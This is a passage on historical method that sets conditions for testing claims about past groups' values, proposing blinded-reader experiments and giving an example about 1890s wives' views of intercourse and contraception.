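- The description says what people who held the value would have refused, regretted or given up for it.
- It names at least one rival value, and a situation in which the two would have led to different choices or answers.
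- It says whether the value belonged to particular people, a group or an institution.
- If the prediction fails and someone adds an exception or a deeper value, they test the new version on evidence they have not already used.

Historians usually can't meet the first condition literally, because they know how things turned out. Newman's tests for genuine development have this problem. One solution is to ask readers who don't know the history to describe a group's values from its early documents, then predict what the group would do when those values called for different actions. Another is to tell some readers the real outcome and others a false one. If readers falsely told that a church accepted contraception in 1968 find as many signs of acceptance in its earlier texts as other readers find of rejection, those signs are weak evidence.

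The second condition excludes claims such as "people have always valued love". A narrower claim is that many wives in the 1890s valued intercourse for the closeness it brought, enough to want it when it could not lead to a child. The rival claim is that they valued it mainly as a way of having children, though they also welcomed the closeness. The narrower claim would be false for women who had praised closeness but lost interest in intercourse after menopause, although they were healthy and still fond of their husbands. It would also be false for women who turned down safe, free contraception because they thought sex without the possibility of a child was not worth having.
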